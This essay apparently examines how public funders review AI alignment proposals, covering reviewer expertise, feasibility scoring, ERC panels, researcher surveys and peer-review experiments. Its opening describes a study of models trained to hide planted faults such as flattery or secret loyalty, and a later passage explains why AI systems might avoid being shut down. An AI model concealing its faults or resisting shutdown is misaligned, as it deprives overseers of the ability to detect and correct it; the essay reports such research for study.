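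Much alignment research now looks like ordinary experimental science. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its fault. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

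With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the fault in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Steering intended to make the models more honest lowered it to 22.3 percent. A reviewer can judge a study like this without any special sympathy for alignment research, because it has a baseline, a clear measure of success and a reported negative result.

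Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers can now measure progress in many areas of the field. For instance, they can have one AI tempt a model to misbehave and another judge the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot over six months in 2025.

Some researchers also reject the label "preparadigmatic" for their own part of the field. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks inherited most of their concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience. For example, they block part of a network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists cool part of a brain. But Sharkey accepts the label as reasonable if the work is seen as a branch of machine learning, which is how many grant reviewers would see it. Sharkey also says the field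 has entered a crisis, partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the basic unit many of these researchers study.

The reply is strong for research on today's models. Part of Wentworth's argument, which predates ChatGPT, is now out of date, since some of the technology that hadn't been invented in 2021 has more than a billion users. The reply is weaker for the goals project, because the nonprofit wants to find goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues put the faults into their models themselves, so they knew which fault each model had. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier audits, including one in which separate teams searched for an objective that researchers had deliberately given a model.

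How easily a fault could be found also depended heavily on how the model had learned it. The best tool in *AuditBench* found the fault in up to 87 percent of runs on some models that had learned it from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned it from examples of the behavior. A goal that arises by accident could be even harder to find.

Leike also concedes that the hardest part remains unsolved. Researchers can still read and understand what today's models do, and many current methods depend on this. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers and made little progress.

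So reviewers should hold different alignment proposals to different standards. A proposal to compare tools for finding planted faults deserves a low score if it has no baseline. The goals project is preparadigmatic only in its first year, while the team searches for a definition. After that, the team could plant known goals in small models and compare its test with questioning the models. Adding this comparison to the plan would probably raise the proposal's scores for both rigor and feasibility.

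### The case for the criteria

A public agency has to be able to tell legislators, auditors and rejected applicants why it chose one project over another, whereas a private foundation can act on a hunch and answer only to its donors. Judging everyone on rigor, feasibility and track record at least lets the agency give reasons that an outsider can examine. Written criteria also help applicants without connections, who would do badly if program officers funded people they found impressive.

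A vague proposal makes a project hard to judge both before and after an award. Suppose the nonprofit promised only to "improve understanding of goals in AI systems". Almost any result would fulfill that promise, so after three years the funder couldn't tell whether the project had been useful or a waste of money. A specific plan especially helps an unknown team, because a reviewer can assess the plan instead of the team's reputation.

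Waiving the criteria on the grounds that important problems are hard to assess is also risky, because bad ideas can be hard to assess too. If five out of 100 obscure proposals are brilliant and reviewers can't tell which, a funder that picks ten will fund an average of 0.5 brilliant projects. Wentworth doesn't ask funders to take obscure proposals on trust, and advises applicants to explain which problems matter most and how they will solve them, with plenty of examples.

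A track record of finished projects shows that an applicant can hire staff, fix broken experiments and write up results. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), a study of Dutch grants, offers some support for considering it. Young researchers whom reviewers ranked higher tended to have more publications and citations before the competition, and the pattern was much the same afterward. Reviewers who favored strong records were therefore, on average, favoring people who continued to produce more. Publications and citations are an imperfect measure of useful research, but they have some value.

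The argument for looking at past work has grown stronger now that AI can write a polished proposal for anyone. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon recently suggested that funders pay more attention to researchers, their teams and their existing work. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) think this makes sense as a response to AI-written applications, but they worry about people who have not yet had the chance to build a record.

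### Evidence on feasibility

Reviewers may give feasibility more weight than funders intend. In *Risk and Reward in Peer Review* (Wu, 2023), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, Wu describes three ways in which US peer review can work against risky proposals:

- Reviewers often choose an overall score freely, so they can let feasibility outweigh novelty and potential impact.
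- When reviewers discuss a proposal, they tend to move their scores toward each other's, and they move further down than up.
- The score needed to win is usually close to the best possible, so one very bad review can sink a proposal that everyone else liked.

Suppose four reviewers give the goals project overall scores of 9, 9, 9 and 3, while a competitor gets four 8s. The averages are 7.5 and 8, so the competitor ranks higher even though three of the four reviewers preferred the goals project. If the reviewers who gave 9s lower their scores slightly after the discussion, the gap grows.

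Wu doesn't say how large these effects are or how often they change an award, and none of the evidence is specific to alignment. The effects can also occur when every reviewer is qualified, since four alignment specialists could produce the same scores if one of them thought the nonprofit's approach was hopeless.

As a remedy, the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan propose asking reviewers separately how likely a project is to succeed and how valuable success would be, then multiplying the answers. Wu's organization planned to test a version in which each extra point for value meant twice the impact. If reviewers gave the goals project a 9 for value and the steering project a 6, success on the goals project would count for eight times as much. The goals project, with a 15 percent chance of success, would then score 1.2 (0.15 × 8) and beat the steering project, which has an 80 percent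 chance and would score 0.8 (0.80 × 1). On an ordinary scale, where 9 is only one and a half times 6, the steering project would win easily.

This method stops reviewers from counting feasibility twice, but if they gave the goals project 8 for value instead of 9, it would lose on the doubling scale too. Nobody can estimate the value of a new definition of goals that accurately, so the method clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

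Another objection, from Trattner and LaRosa, is that a feasibility score can partly measure how much earlier funders have spent. They imagine one researcher who wants to study AI-driven news in a language with few speakers, and another who wants to study a popular English-language system. The first has no dataset, agreed measure of success or partner in the news business, while the second has data, measures and early results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always do so, the lack of earlier research will keep the smaller language poorly studied.

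The steering project has the same advantage. Somebody already paid for the vehicle, and other researchers have spent years developing verification software and agreeing on what an error bound is. The nonprofit wants to do the equivalent work for goals, and loses points because nobody has done it. A project that is ready is more likely to succeed this time, but Trattner and LaRosa argue that a series of reasonable decisions about single proposals can leave a whole subject unable to compete, and that no single panel can fix this. They don't measure how often readiness decides a competition.

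### Evidence on track record

A similar worry about track record is that researchers who have won grants keep winning them because they won before. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will be given more. It is hard to study because past winners may simply be better researchers.

Bol and colleagues got around this by studying a Dutch program for recent PhDs that funded everyone above a cutoff score and nobody below it. Applicants just above and just below the line had almost the same scores, so luck largely decided which of them won. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much money from later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 that doesn't include the first grant of €250,000. They were also more likely to become full professors. Yet the researchers found no sign that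 the first grant had led to more publications or citations.

The reason for the gap matters a lot to the nonprofit. Of the narrow winners, 59 percent applied for the program's midcareer grant and 26 percent won one. Of the narrow losers, 40 percent applied and 10 percent won. Among those who applied, then, 44 percent of the winners succeeded, compared with 25 percent of the losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25 percent of the time, about 15 percent of them would have won, closing roughly a third of the gap. The rest could come from reviewers being impressed by the earlier grant, or from winners writing better proposals because the grant gave them time and money to prepare.

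A much larger study by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) and its partners examined more than 100,000 applications to 14 programs at six funders in four countries. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, the effect appeared across all the funders and countries. The main cause was that earlier winners applied more often, not that reviewers favored them.

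This evidence weakens the idea that reviewers automatically reward past grants. It doesn't rule out that they misjudged the nonprofit, because both studies were about individual scientists in established systems of research funding, and neither compared journal papers with forum posts. But it does suggest that a rejection could do lasting damage even if the reviewers were right. Three researchers at a small nonprofit may conclude from one failed application that public money isn't for them, and their absence from the next round would look like a lack of interest. RoRI reports that the study's leader, Vincent Traag, suggested an easy improvement, which is for funders to tell applicants how close they came and encourage the near misses to try again.

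Trattner and LaRosa suggest small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty they resolve. For the goals project, this might mean $100,000 over nine months to produce a definition and test it on a few small models with planted goals. The nonprofit would have to show less in advance, the funder would risk an eighth of the money, and the team would finish with a result that later reviewers could check. To judge the new definition, the funder would still need at least one reviewer who knew why the earlier ones had failed.

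## Who is in the reviewer pool: published panels and surveys of AI researchers

To send the goals project to someone who knows why earlier definitions failed, a funder needs such a person in its reviewer pool. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research led by individual scientists, unusually names its panel members, so its pool can be examined directly. It has no AI safety program, so an alignment proposal competes with proposals from the rest of computer science. Researchers at British universities can apply because the UK joined the EU's research program in 2024.

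### The European Research Council's computer science panels

In February 2026 the ERC (2026) named the 17 computer scientists on its panel for Consolidator Grants, which go to midcareer researchers. In July the ERC (2026) named the 18 on its latest panel for Advanced Grants, which go to established research leaders. The lists don't include the panelists' fields. The table sorts panelists by the subject they are best known for and counts each person once.

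| Main field | Advanced Grant panel | Consolidator Grant panel |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI, including vision and language | Monz, Pajdla, Rückert, Saeys | Kaski, Khan, Walsh, Weiss, Yao |
| Databases, search and knowledge representation | Calvanese, Mamoulis, Pasi | Jensen |
| Algorithms, logic and computational mathematics | Ben-Or, Birgin, Goldberg | Fomin, Goranko, Guglielmi |
| Distributed systems and hardware | Attiya, Kermarrec, Ros | Atienza Alonso |
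| Security and cryptography | Piessens, Sabelfeld | De Capitani di Vimercati, Dziembowski, Pietrzak |
| Software engineering and formal methods | Apel, Graf | Podelski, Silva |
| Human-computer interaction, graphics and visualization | Brewster | Isenberg, Sorkine-Hornung |

None of the 35 is best known for alignment research, but two have worked close to it. Samuel Kaski has studied AI assistants that work out what a user wants while helping, and Christof Monz has co-written a paper on grading translations with a model trained on human preferences, a technique that alignment researchers also use. This count is based on what people are best known for, so it can miss an occasional alignment paper by someone known for other work.

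The complaint is therefore right that these panels lack alignment specialists, but mostly wrong about who sits on them instead. Nine members work mainly in machine learning and AI, four in software engineering or formal methods, and none in fairness research. The other 22 work in other areas of computer science. An expert in databases or cryptography is more likely to review an alignment proposal than an expert in formal proofs of safety is.

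The absence of specialists also doesn't suggest that the ERC avoids them, since it could be due to chance. If one in 100 senior computer scientists specialized in alignment, 35 people picked at random would include no specialist about 70 percent of the time. Even if one in 20 did, this would happen about 17 percent of the time.

Under the ERC's *Guide for Peer Reviewers* (2024), panel members act as generalists, and usually two to five outside specialists, called remote referees, also review each proposal. Any researcher in the world can be a remote referee, so the ERC could ask almost any alignment specialist who is willing to work unpaid.

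But the remote referees join only in the second of two steps, so they never see an alignment proposal that the panel rejects in the first. The panel can get help earlier from members of other panels, which might make a difference. Herman Cappelen, a philosopher who has co-written a paper on how humanity might survive advanced AI, is on the Advanced Grant panel for philosophy and literature. Marco Baroni, who helped find individual units in a language model that track whether a noun is singular or plural, is on the Consolidator Grant panel for the human mind. Either could advise the computer science panel if one of its members asked.

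Outsiders can't check how well the remote referees' expertise fits the proposals they review, because the ERC publishes their names only once a year, in a combined list for all its calls. Since its 2025 work program, the ERC (2025) has published panel members' names at the start of an evaluation if they consent. That is too late for applicants to tailor their proposals to the panel, but it lets other researchers notice a gap in expertise before the panel decides.

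### The European Commission's lists of evaluators

The European Commission runs most of the EU's other research competitions through its Horizon Europe program. It picks evaluators from a database that anyone can join. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) says it will publish the evaluators' names every year, with their areas of expertise "if applicable". The 2021 list gave both names and scientific fields, according to *List of expert evaluators for Horizon Europe 2021 published*, a notice from NKS MSC, a German advice service for applicants.

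A count like the one for the ERC requires knowing which evaluators judged which competition, and the Commission doesn't promise to provide that information. A list covering a whole year mixes people who judged AI proposals with people who judged proposals on batteries or soil. Field labels can also be too broad, since "artificial intelligence" could describe an alignment specialist or someone who optimizes delivery routes. To test the complaint, an outsider would need the evaluators' names for each call and a short description of each person's research.

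The Commission's recruitment notices show what expertise its staff are looking for. In February 2026, HaDEA (2026), the agency that manages its digital research calls, advertised for evaluators who know about AI agents, multi-agent systems, and trustworthy and explainable AI. The notice doesn't mention alignment or frontier risk. An alignment researcher could reasonably register under "trustworthy AI", but so could a fairness researcher or an expert on medical software.

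Besides expertise, the Commission considers reviewers' languages, geography, gender and employment sector, as well as regular rotation. Rotation is sensible in a large field, but if only a dozen qualified people have registered, a funder that uses four new ones each year will run out after three years.

### What AI researchers think about the risks

Surveys cover far more people than panel lists do, but few respondents are known to have reviewed a grant. The surveys can only show what kind of reviewer a funder is likely to get when it picks an AI researcher who doesn't specialize in alignment.

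*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest of these surveys. In the fall of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and about 15 percent of them, or 2,778 people, responded.

Most of the respondents took the risks seriously. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and its median answer was 5 percent. A second group estimated the chance of the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. Its median answer was 10 percent, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the researchers evidently hadn't settled on firm numbers. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

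About 70 percent also wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey's definition of safety research included measuring bias and formally verifying AI systems, so a respondent who cared only about biased loan decisions could have agreed without supporting alignment research.

Another question, closer to what a grant reviewer has to decide, was about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem. In this version, a machine's goal leaves out something people care about, and the machine pushes it to an extreme. For example, a machine told only to maximize a factory's output might ignore pollution. Of those who answered, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today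 than other problems.

A reviewer with these views would probably give the goals project a high score for importance and a low one for feasibility. Under a pass-all rule, the low score alone could get the project rejected, even though the reviewer agreed with the applicants about what matters.

The survey has limits as a guide to reviewers. Its respondents included junior researchers whom a public funder would not yet invite to review, and researchers with strong opinions about AI's future may have been more likely to reply. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023. Most importantly, respondents read an explanation of the alignment problem before answering questions about it, so their answers don't show how many already understood it.

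### What AI researchers know

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with specific ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources. They would also tend to avoid being shut down, because a system can't fetch coffee or prove theorems once it is switched off.

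Yet 78 percent agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 57 percent agreed without having heard of the term. This suggests that a typical AI researcher on a review panel would be sympathetic to alignment research but poorly informed about it.

With a sample of 111 people, the 21 percent could be off by about eight points in either direction by chance, and by more if the sample was unrepresentative. If the figure is accurate, three experts picked at random would all be unfamiliar with the term about half the time, and five experts about 31 percent of the time. Program officers don't pick reviewers at random, so a competent one should do better.

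Knowing the term is also an imperfect test of whether someone can review alignment research. A robotics researcher may have seen many machines exploit a badly written goal without knowing what alignment researchers call it. An expert on the inner workings of language models can judge an interpretability experiment without having read arguments about shutdown. Knowing about instrumental convergence matters more when reviewing a proposal on whether AI agents will resist being turned off.

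### Unfamiliarity and disagreement

Field found that experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts. This counts against the idea that most skeptical researchers have studied the arguments and rejected them.

Field's finding doesn't show that learning the concepts would change researchers' minds, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start with the basic concepts, which makes sense if ignorance causes the lack of concern. An experiment could test whether it does by teaching the concepts to half of a group of researchers and then comparing the two halves' views.

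A funder should treat reviewers' ignorance and disagreement differently. Suppose two reviewers give the goals project a 3. One has missed the point of the project and asks why the team doesn't just measure the model's accuracy. A page of background or a better-matched reviewer would fix this. The other knows the literature well and argues that language models don't have stable goals, so the team has nothing to define. The second objection may be wrong, but it is an expert one, and the nonprofit should have to answer it.

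If the funder removed the second reviewer too, it would be choosing reviewers for their conclusions. Toby Walsh, who sits on the ERC's Consolidator Grant panel, is a real example of informed disagreement. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) gives several reasons why machines might not improve themselves in a runaway process, including that each improvement may be harder than the last. Walsh also takes the dangers of AI seriously, and has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. An alignment researcher might dread having Walsh as a reviewer, but couldn't fairly claim that Walsh had never considered the arguments.

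A funder can't tell from scores alone whether a reviewer misunderstood a proposal or understood it and disagreed. It could ask reviewers, before they score, to summarize the problem the proposal addresses and the best reason to think that problem matters. Reviewers who can't do this need help, but those who can should stay on the panel even if they still object.

### Fairness researchers and alignment researchers

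None of the 35 ERC panel members is a fairness specialist, but a program aimed at AI safety would be more likely to recruit some. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) examined how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They sorted 6,442 papers from 12 major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety and ethics, then mapped their co-authorships. The ethics group covers present harms such as social bias, so it includes fairness research.

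More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed a small number of the connecting authors from the network, the separation grew sharply.

The 80 percent figure should be compared with what chance would produce. With coauthors chosen at random, half of all collaborations would stay inside one community if the two were equal in size, and 82 percent would if one community wrote 90 percent of the papers. Researchers also mostly write with people in their own laboratory, and they can read work by people they never write with. The dependence on a few connecting authors is therefore better evidence of a divide than the 80 percent figure.

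If a program officer searches for experts on "responsible AI" and then excludes an alignment team's recent collaborators, fairness researchers will make up a larger share of the remaining pool, because few of them have written with alignment researchers. The few people who know both fields would be especially useful as reviewers, but they have more conflicts of interest because they have coauthors in both.

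Some researchers who study AI's social effects also distrust the alignment community's way of working. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a community with roots in concern for the very long-term future and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They argue that the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, so outsiders need to understand this culture before evaluating the community's claims.

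A fairness researcher who accepts this account might see the nonprofit's forum posts as signs of membership in a closed group, while an alignment specialist would see a track record. The account also gives a reason not to fill a panel with insiders, since reviewers who learned the subject on the same forums as the applicants may share their assumptions and not think to question them. But Ahmed and colleagues studied a community's culture, not its grant decisions, and a shared culture doesn't make a research result false.

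The same problem would arise if alignment researchers reviewed fairness proposals. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may give a study of biased loan decisions a low score for importance, however good its methods. A fairness researcher may see a study of scheming AI as a distraction from the people AI is harming now. Conflict-of-interest rules do little to prevent this. The ERC counts scientific rivalry or hostility toward the lead applicant as a conflict, but a reviewer can think a whole subject unimportant without having anything against the applicant.

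### The view that safety is a broad field

Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) would question the premise that these panels lack safety experts. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, they reviewed 383 papers, mainly peer-reviewed, and found much practical work on the safety of current systems, such as making models robust against attacks and easier to interpret. They argue that presenting AI safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently.

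If they are right, the ERC panels look much better qualified. Of the 35 members, 17 could claim some relevant expertise: nine work on machine learning and AI, five on security and cryptography, and three on formal methods. The share of qualified reviewers is therefore about half if "qualified" means knowing about AI safety broadly, and zero if it means specializing in alignment.

The broad view is convincing for many proposals. A security researcher is well suited to judge a project on attackers who trick chatbots into giving dangerous instructions. Security researchers have also long studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviors built into a program and triggered by a secret signal, so they would quickly understand a study of planted faults such as *AuditBench*.

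A literature review based mainly on peer-reviewed papers will find less of the alignment work that appears only as preprints and forum posts, which makes established fields look like a larger part of AI safety than they are. Expertise from those fields also helps with some parts of a proposal more than others. A cryptographer might spot a mistake in a proof about honest AI, but would probably not know whether a nonprofit's new definition of a goal repeats one that other researchers abandoned two years ago.

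## Experiments on how a reviewer's expertise changes scores

A cryptographer who reviews the goals project will probably miss flaws that an alignment specialist would notice. The cryptographer might therefore give it a higher score, although the complaint assumes that the missed flaws hurt the project. Researchers have tested how expertise affects scores, mainly with medical proposals, and found that specialists are harsher in some settings and more generous in others.

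### Where specialists are harsher

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the cleanest test, run with a US medical school that was offering grants for research on hormone-related diseases. The school received 150 short proposals, and 142 of its faculty each scored 15 of them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. A random draw decided who read which proposals, so specialists didn't get better or worse ones than anyone else. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's names.

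About a third of the reviewers had published on these diseases, another third had not but had co-written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the subject. The researchers measured intellectual distance with the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. A proposal that shared many keywords with a reviewer's papers counted as close to that reviewer.

Reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant reviewers did, after adjusting for differences between the proposals and for each reviewer's general leniency. Rivalry doesn't seem to explain this. Scores fell steadily as reviewers' expertise got closer to the proposal, whereas marking down competitors should cause a sharp drop for the very closest proposals.

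Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more about a proposal, and that most of what they notice counts against it. Anyone on a medical faculty can understand why a new treatment for diabetes would be valuable, but it may take a specialist to notice that the mice in the proposal don't develop the right kind of diabetes.

The choice of reviewers also changed the ranking. When the researchers ranked the 150 proposals using only the scores of each one's closest experts, the average proposal moved about 32 places, compared with about 50 if the list were shuffled at random. Some of this movement is noise, because an average of a few experts' scores is less stable than an average of about 14 reviewers' scores. The experiment can't show directly which reviewers were more accurate, since nobody knows how good the proposals were.

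Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found the same pattern in ordinary grant review. They analyzed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications from 2009 to 2012. Reviewers knew who the applicants were, worked alone and rated their own expertise. The most expert reviewers scored applications about 0.8 points more harshly than the least expert on a five-point scale. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which ran the review for the funder, had recruited reviewers for their knowledge, so the study compares specialists with people who knew the subject fairly well and provides little evidence about complete outsiders.

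Gallo and colleagues also looked at applicants outside universities, who submitted about a third of the applications. Academic reviewers scored them only 0.07 points worse than academic applicants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is evidence against professors automatically marking down outsiders. However, these biomedical applicants may have had longer track records than a small AI safety nonprofit has.

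### Where specialists favor their own field

Committees of scientists judge applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) asked whether committee members favor applicants whose work is related to their own, and whether they judge those applicants more accurately. Li counted an applicant's work as related if the committee member had cited it.

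Good scientists get cited more, so a committee that funds applicants its members have cited may be choosing well rather than playing favorites. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members. Some were cited by permanent members, who have more influence, and others by temporary ones. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that the two groups were similar in quality. If applicants cited by permanent members still won more grants, the likely reason was the influence of the members who knew their work.

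Li found that related applicants had an advantage that their quality didn't explain, but that reviewers were also better at telling good projects from bad ones in their own area. According to Gallo and colleagues, using these connections raised the correlation between funding decisions and project quality by 30 percent. Li concluded that the benefits of expertise were at least as large as the harm from bias, so a funder that insists on impartial reviewers may fund worse projects. This is an argument against strict conflict-of-interest rules in a small field like alignment.

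The harm may fall mostly on outsiders, though. In an article by the American Economic Association, Li says that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might decide not to enter a field that looks "very clubby". A measure of which existing applicants win would not count those students.

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) studied 5,769 proposals and 72 reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. It used a language model to compare the text of each proposal with each reviewer's publications, then followed the funded projects for at least five years.

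Specialists gave slightly better scores than other reviewers, and only the specialists' scores predicted how many publications and citations a project later had. The researchers sorted scores into five equal bands. A project had about 20 percent fewer publications and 63 percent fewer citations for each band lower that a specialist scored it.

Specialists' low scores were usually accurate, but many of the projects they rated very highly had disappointing results. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may overestimate the importance of their own subject or deliberately promote it. The foundation didn't assign reviewers at random, so specialists may have received proposals whose results were easier to predict.

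### Why the results differ

| Study | Did reviewers know who had applied? | What made a reviewer "close" | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | No | Shared keywords | Lower scores |
| Gallo and colleagues | Yes | Reviewer's own rating of expertise | Lower scores |
| Li | Yes | Having cited the applicant | Better chance of a grant |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Yes | Similar publications | Slightly higher scores |

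Hiding the applicants' names can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers in Gallo's data knew the names and specialists were still harsher.

The reviewers' role is a more promising explanation. Li and Franzoni studied standing committees, whose members meet, argue and divide money among subjects. A committee member who wants more research on the pancreas has a reason to score those proposals highly and a chance to defend them in the meeting. Boudreau's reviewers didn't meet. Gallo's typically read one application each and never discussed it, so they had little opportunity to help their field.

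The kind of closeness also matters. A reviewer who has cited an applicant's work probably respects it, while one who works on the same subject may think the applicant's approach is wrong. The same reviewer could hold both views. For example, an alignment specialist might trust the nonprofit's researchers because of their forum posts and still find several flaws in their plan.

The studies agree more on whether specialists judge proposals better than on whether they score them more generously. Li and Franzoni both found that specialists were better judges, and Boudreau's team found indirect signs of this among the strongest proposals. So the complaint is better supported if it says that nonspecialists' scores are less informative about alignment proposals than if it says that those scores are too low.

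Prestige doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. At the Danish foundation, reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over funding decisions, but their scores didn't predict results any better than other reviewers' scores. A panel of eminent computer scientists, like the ERC's, may therefore have a lot of influence over whether an alignment proposal is funded without judging it very accurately.

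### Novel and interdisciplinary proposals

Boudreau and colleagues also measured how novel each proposal was by counting the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Nearly all of this drop came from the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, novelty raised scores, so these reviewers seem to have liked new ideas up to a point.

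The penalty for novelty was about the same whether or not the reviewer was a specialist. If alignment reviewers behave the same way, giving the goals project to specialists won't protect it from this penalty. But the evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. They adjusted for applicants' publications and the proposals' topics and format, but still couldn't rule out that very novel projects are worse on average.

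Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas do badly when a funder takes a simple average of scores, because they are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer. Boudreau's data don't quite fit this account, since reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores but disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones.

Alignment proposals often combine subjects. The goals project, for example, needs machine learning for the experiments and perhaps philosophy to work out what a goal is. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, looked at all 18,476 proposals submitted to an Australian basic research program over five years. Applicants had to list each proposal's research fields and give each field a percentage. The researchers scored proposals as more interdisciplinary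 if the percentages were evenly spread and the fields were distantly related.

More interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded. The fitted chance of funding falls from about 20 percent for a proposal in a single field to about 15 percent for the most interdisciplinary proposal possible. The pattern held in nearly all fields, so collaboration between strong and weak subjects doesn't fully explain it.

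Poorly matched reviewers are one possible cause. Bromham and colleagues also mention that interdisciplinary proposals may be less focused, harder to explain or not as good on average. They had no data on who reviewed each proposal, so they couldn't separate these causes. Their results do suggest that EPSRC's practice of recruiting reviewers for each field in a proposal addresses a real problem.

### How much reviewers agree

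Even reviewers who judge the same applications by the same criteria often disagree widely. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement on which applications were better, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research. However, NIH had eventually funded all 25, and it is harder to rank good applications than to separate good from bad.

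Discussion made reviewers agree more with others on their own panel, but not with reviewers on other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within a panel but slightly below zero between panels. A unanimous panel therefore doesn't mean that another panel would have reached the same conclusion.

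Part of the trouble is that reviewers use the scale differently. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) explains that each reviewer consistently gave worse scores to applications in which they had found more weaknesses. But after finding three weaknesses, one reviewer might give a good score and another a poor one.

A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), suggests that adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Most disagreement depended on the particular pairing of reviewer and application. The analysis used 89,284 reviews, after exclusions, from four Norwegian funders. Most came from the national research council, which covers technology and mathematics as well as medicine.

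Specialists disagreed with each other about 15 percent more than general panel members did, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The difference is small, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Specialists may know more about the open disputes in a subject, or funders may send them the most difficult applications.

Hesselberg and colleagues also estimated how many reviewers a funder would need for a dependable average. At the research council, differences between applications accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in single scores. If *r* is that share and *k* is the number of reviewers, the reliability of the average is

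*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With four reviewers, reliability is about 0.54. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 11 reviewers, with a range of 8 to 14 across the four funders. Few funders can find 11 willing reviewers for one proposal, let alone 11 who know alignment research.

Agreement between reviewers isn't always low. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement in an EU program where about three experts assess each proposal. They think the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this.

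Disagreement between reviewers matters most near the funding cutoff. According to the review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, one analysis of NIH grants found that scores identified the top 2 percent of applications fairly well but barely predicted which of the next 18 percent would do better. NIH's cutoff usually falls between the top 10 and 20 percent. So whether a good but not obviously brilliant alignment proposal gets funded may depend largely on luck, and a single rejection is poor evidence of bias.

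### What happens when reviewers see each other's scores

At NSF, panelists see the ad hoc reviewers' ratings after submitting their own. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how reviewers respond to this kind of information. In two medical grant competitions, 369 reviewers scored proposals online and then saw scores that appeared to come from other experts. The researchers had invented these scores, making some higher and some lower than the reviewer's own. Reviewers could then revise their scores.

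Reviewers who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.73 points on average, on a scale that went up to 8 or 9, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.46 points. In the second competition, the researchers also asked reviewers for their reasons. Those who saw low scores often went back to the proposal and found more problems with it, whereas those who saw high scores were more likely to say they trusted their own judgment.

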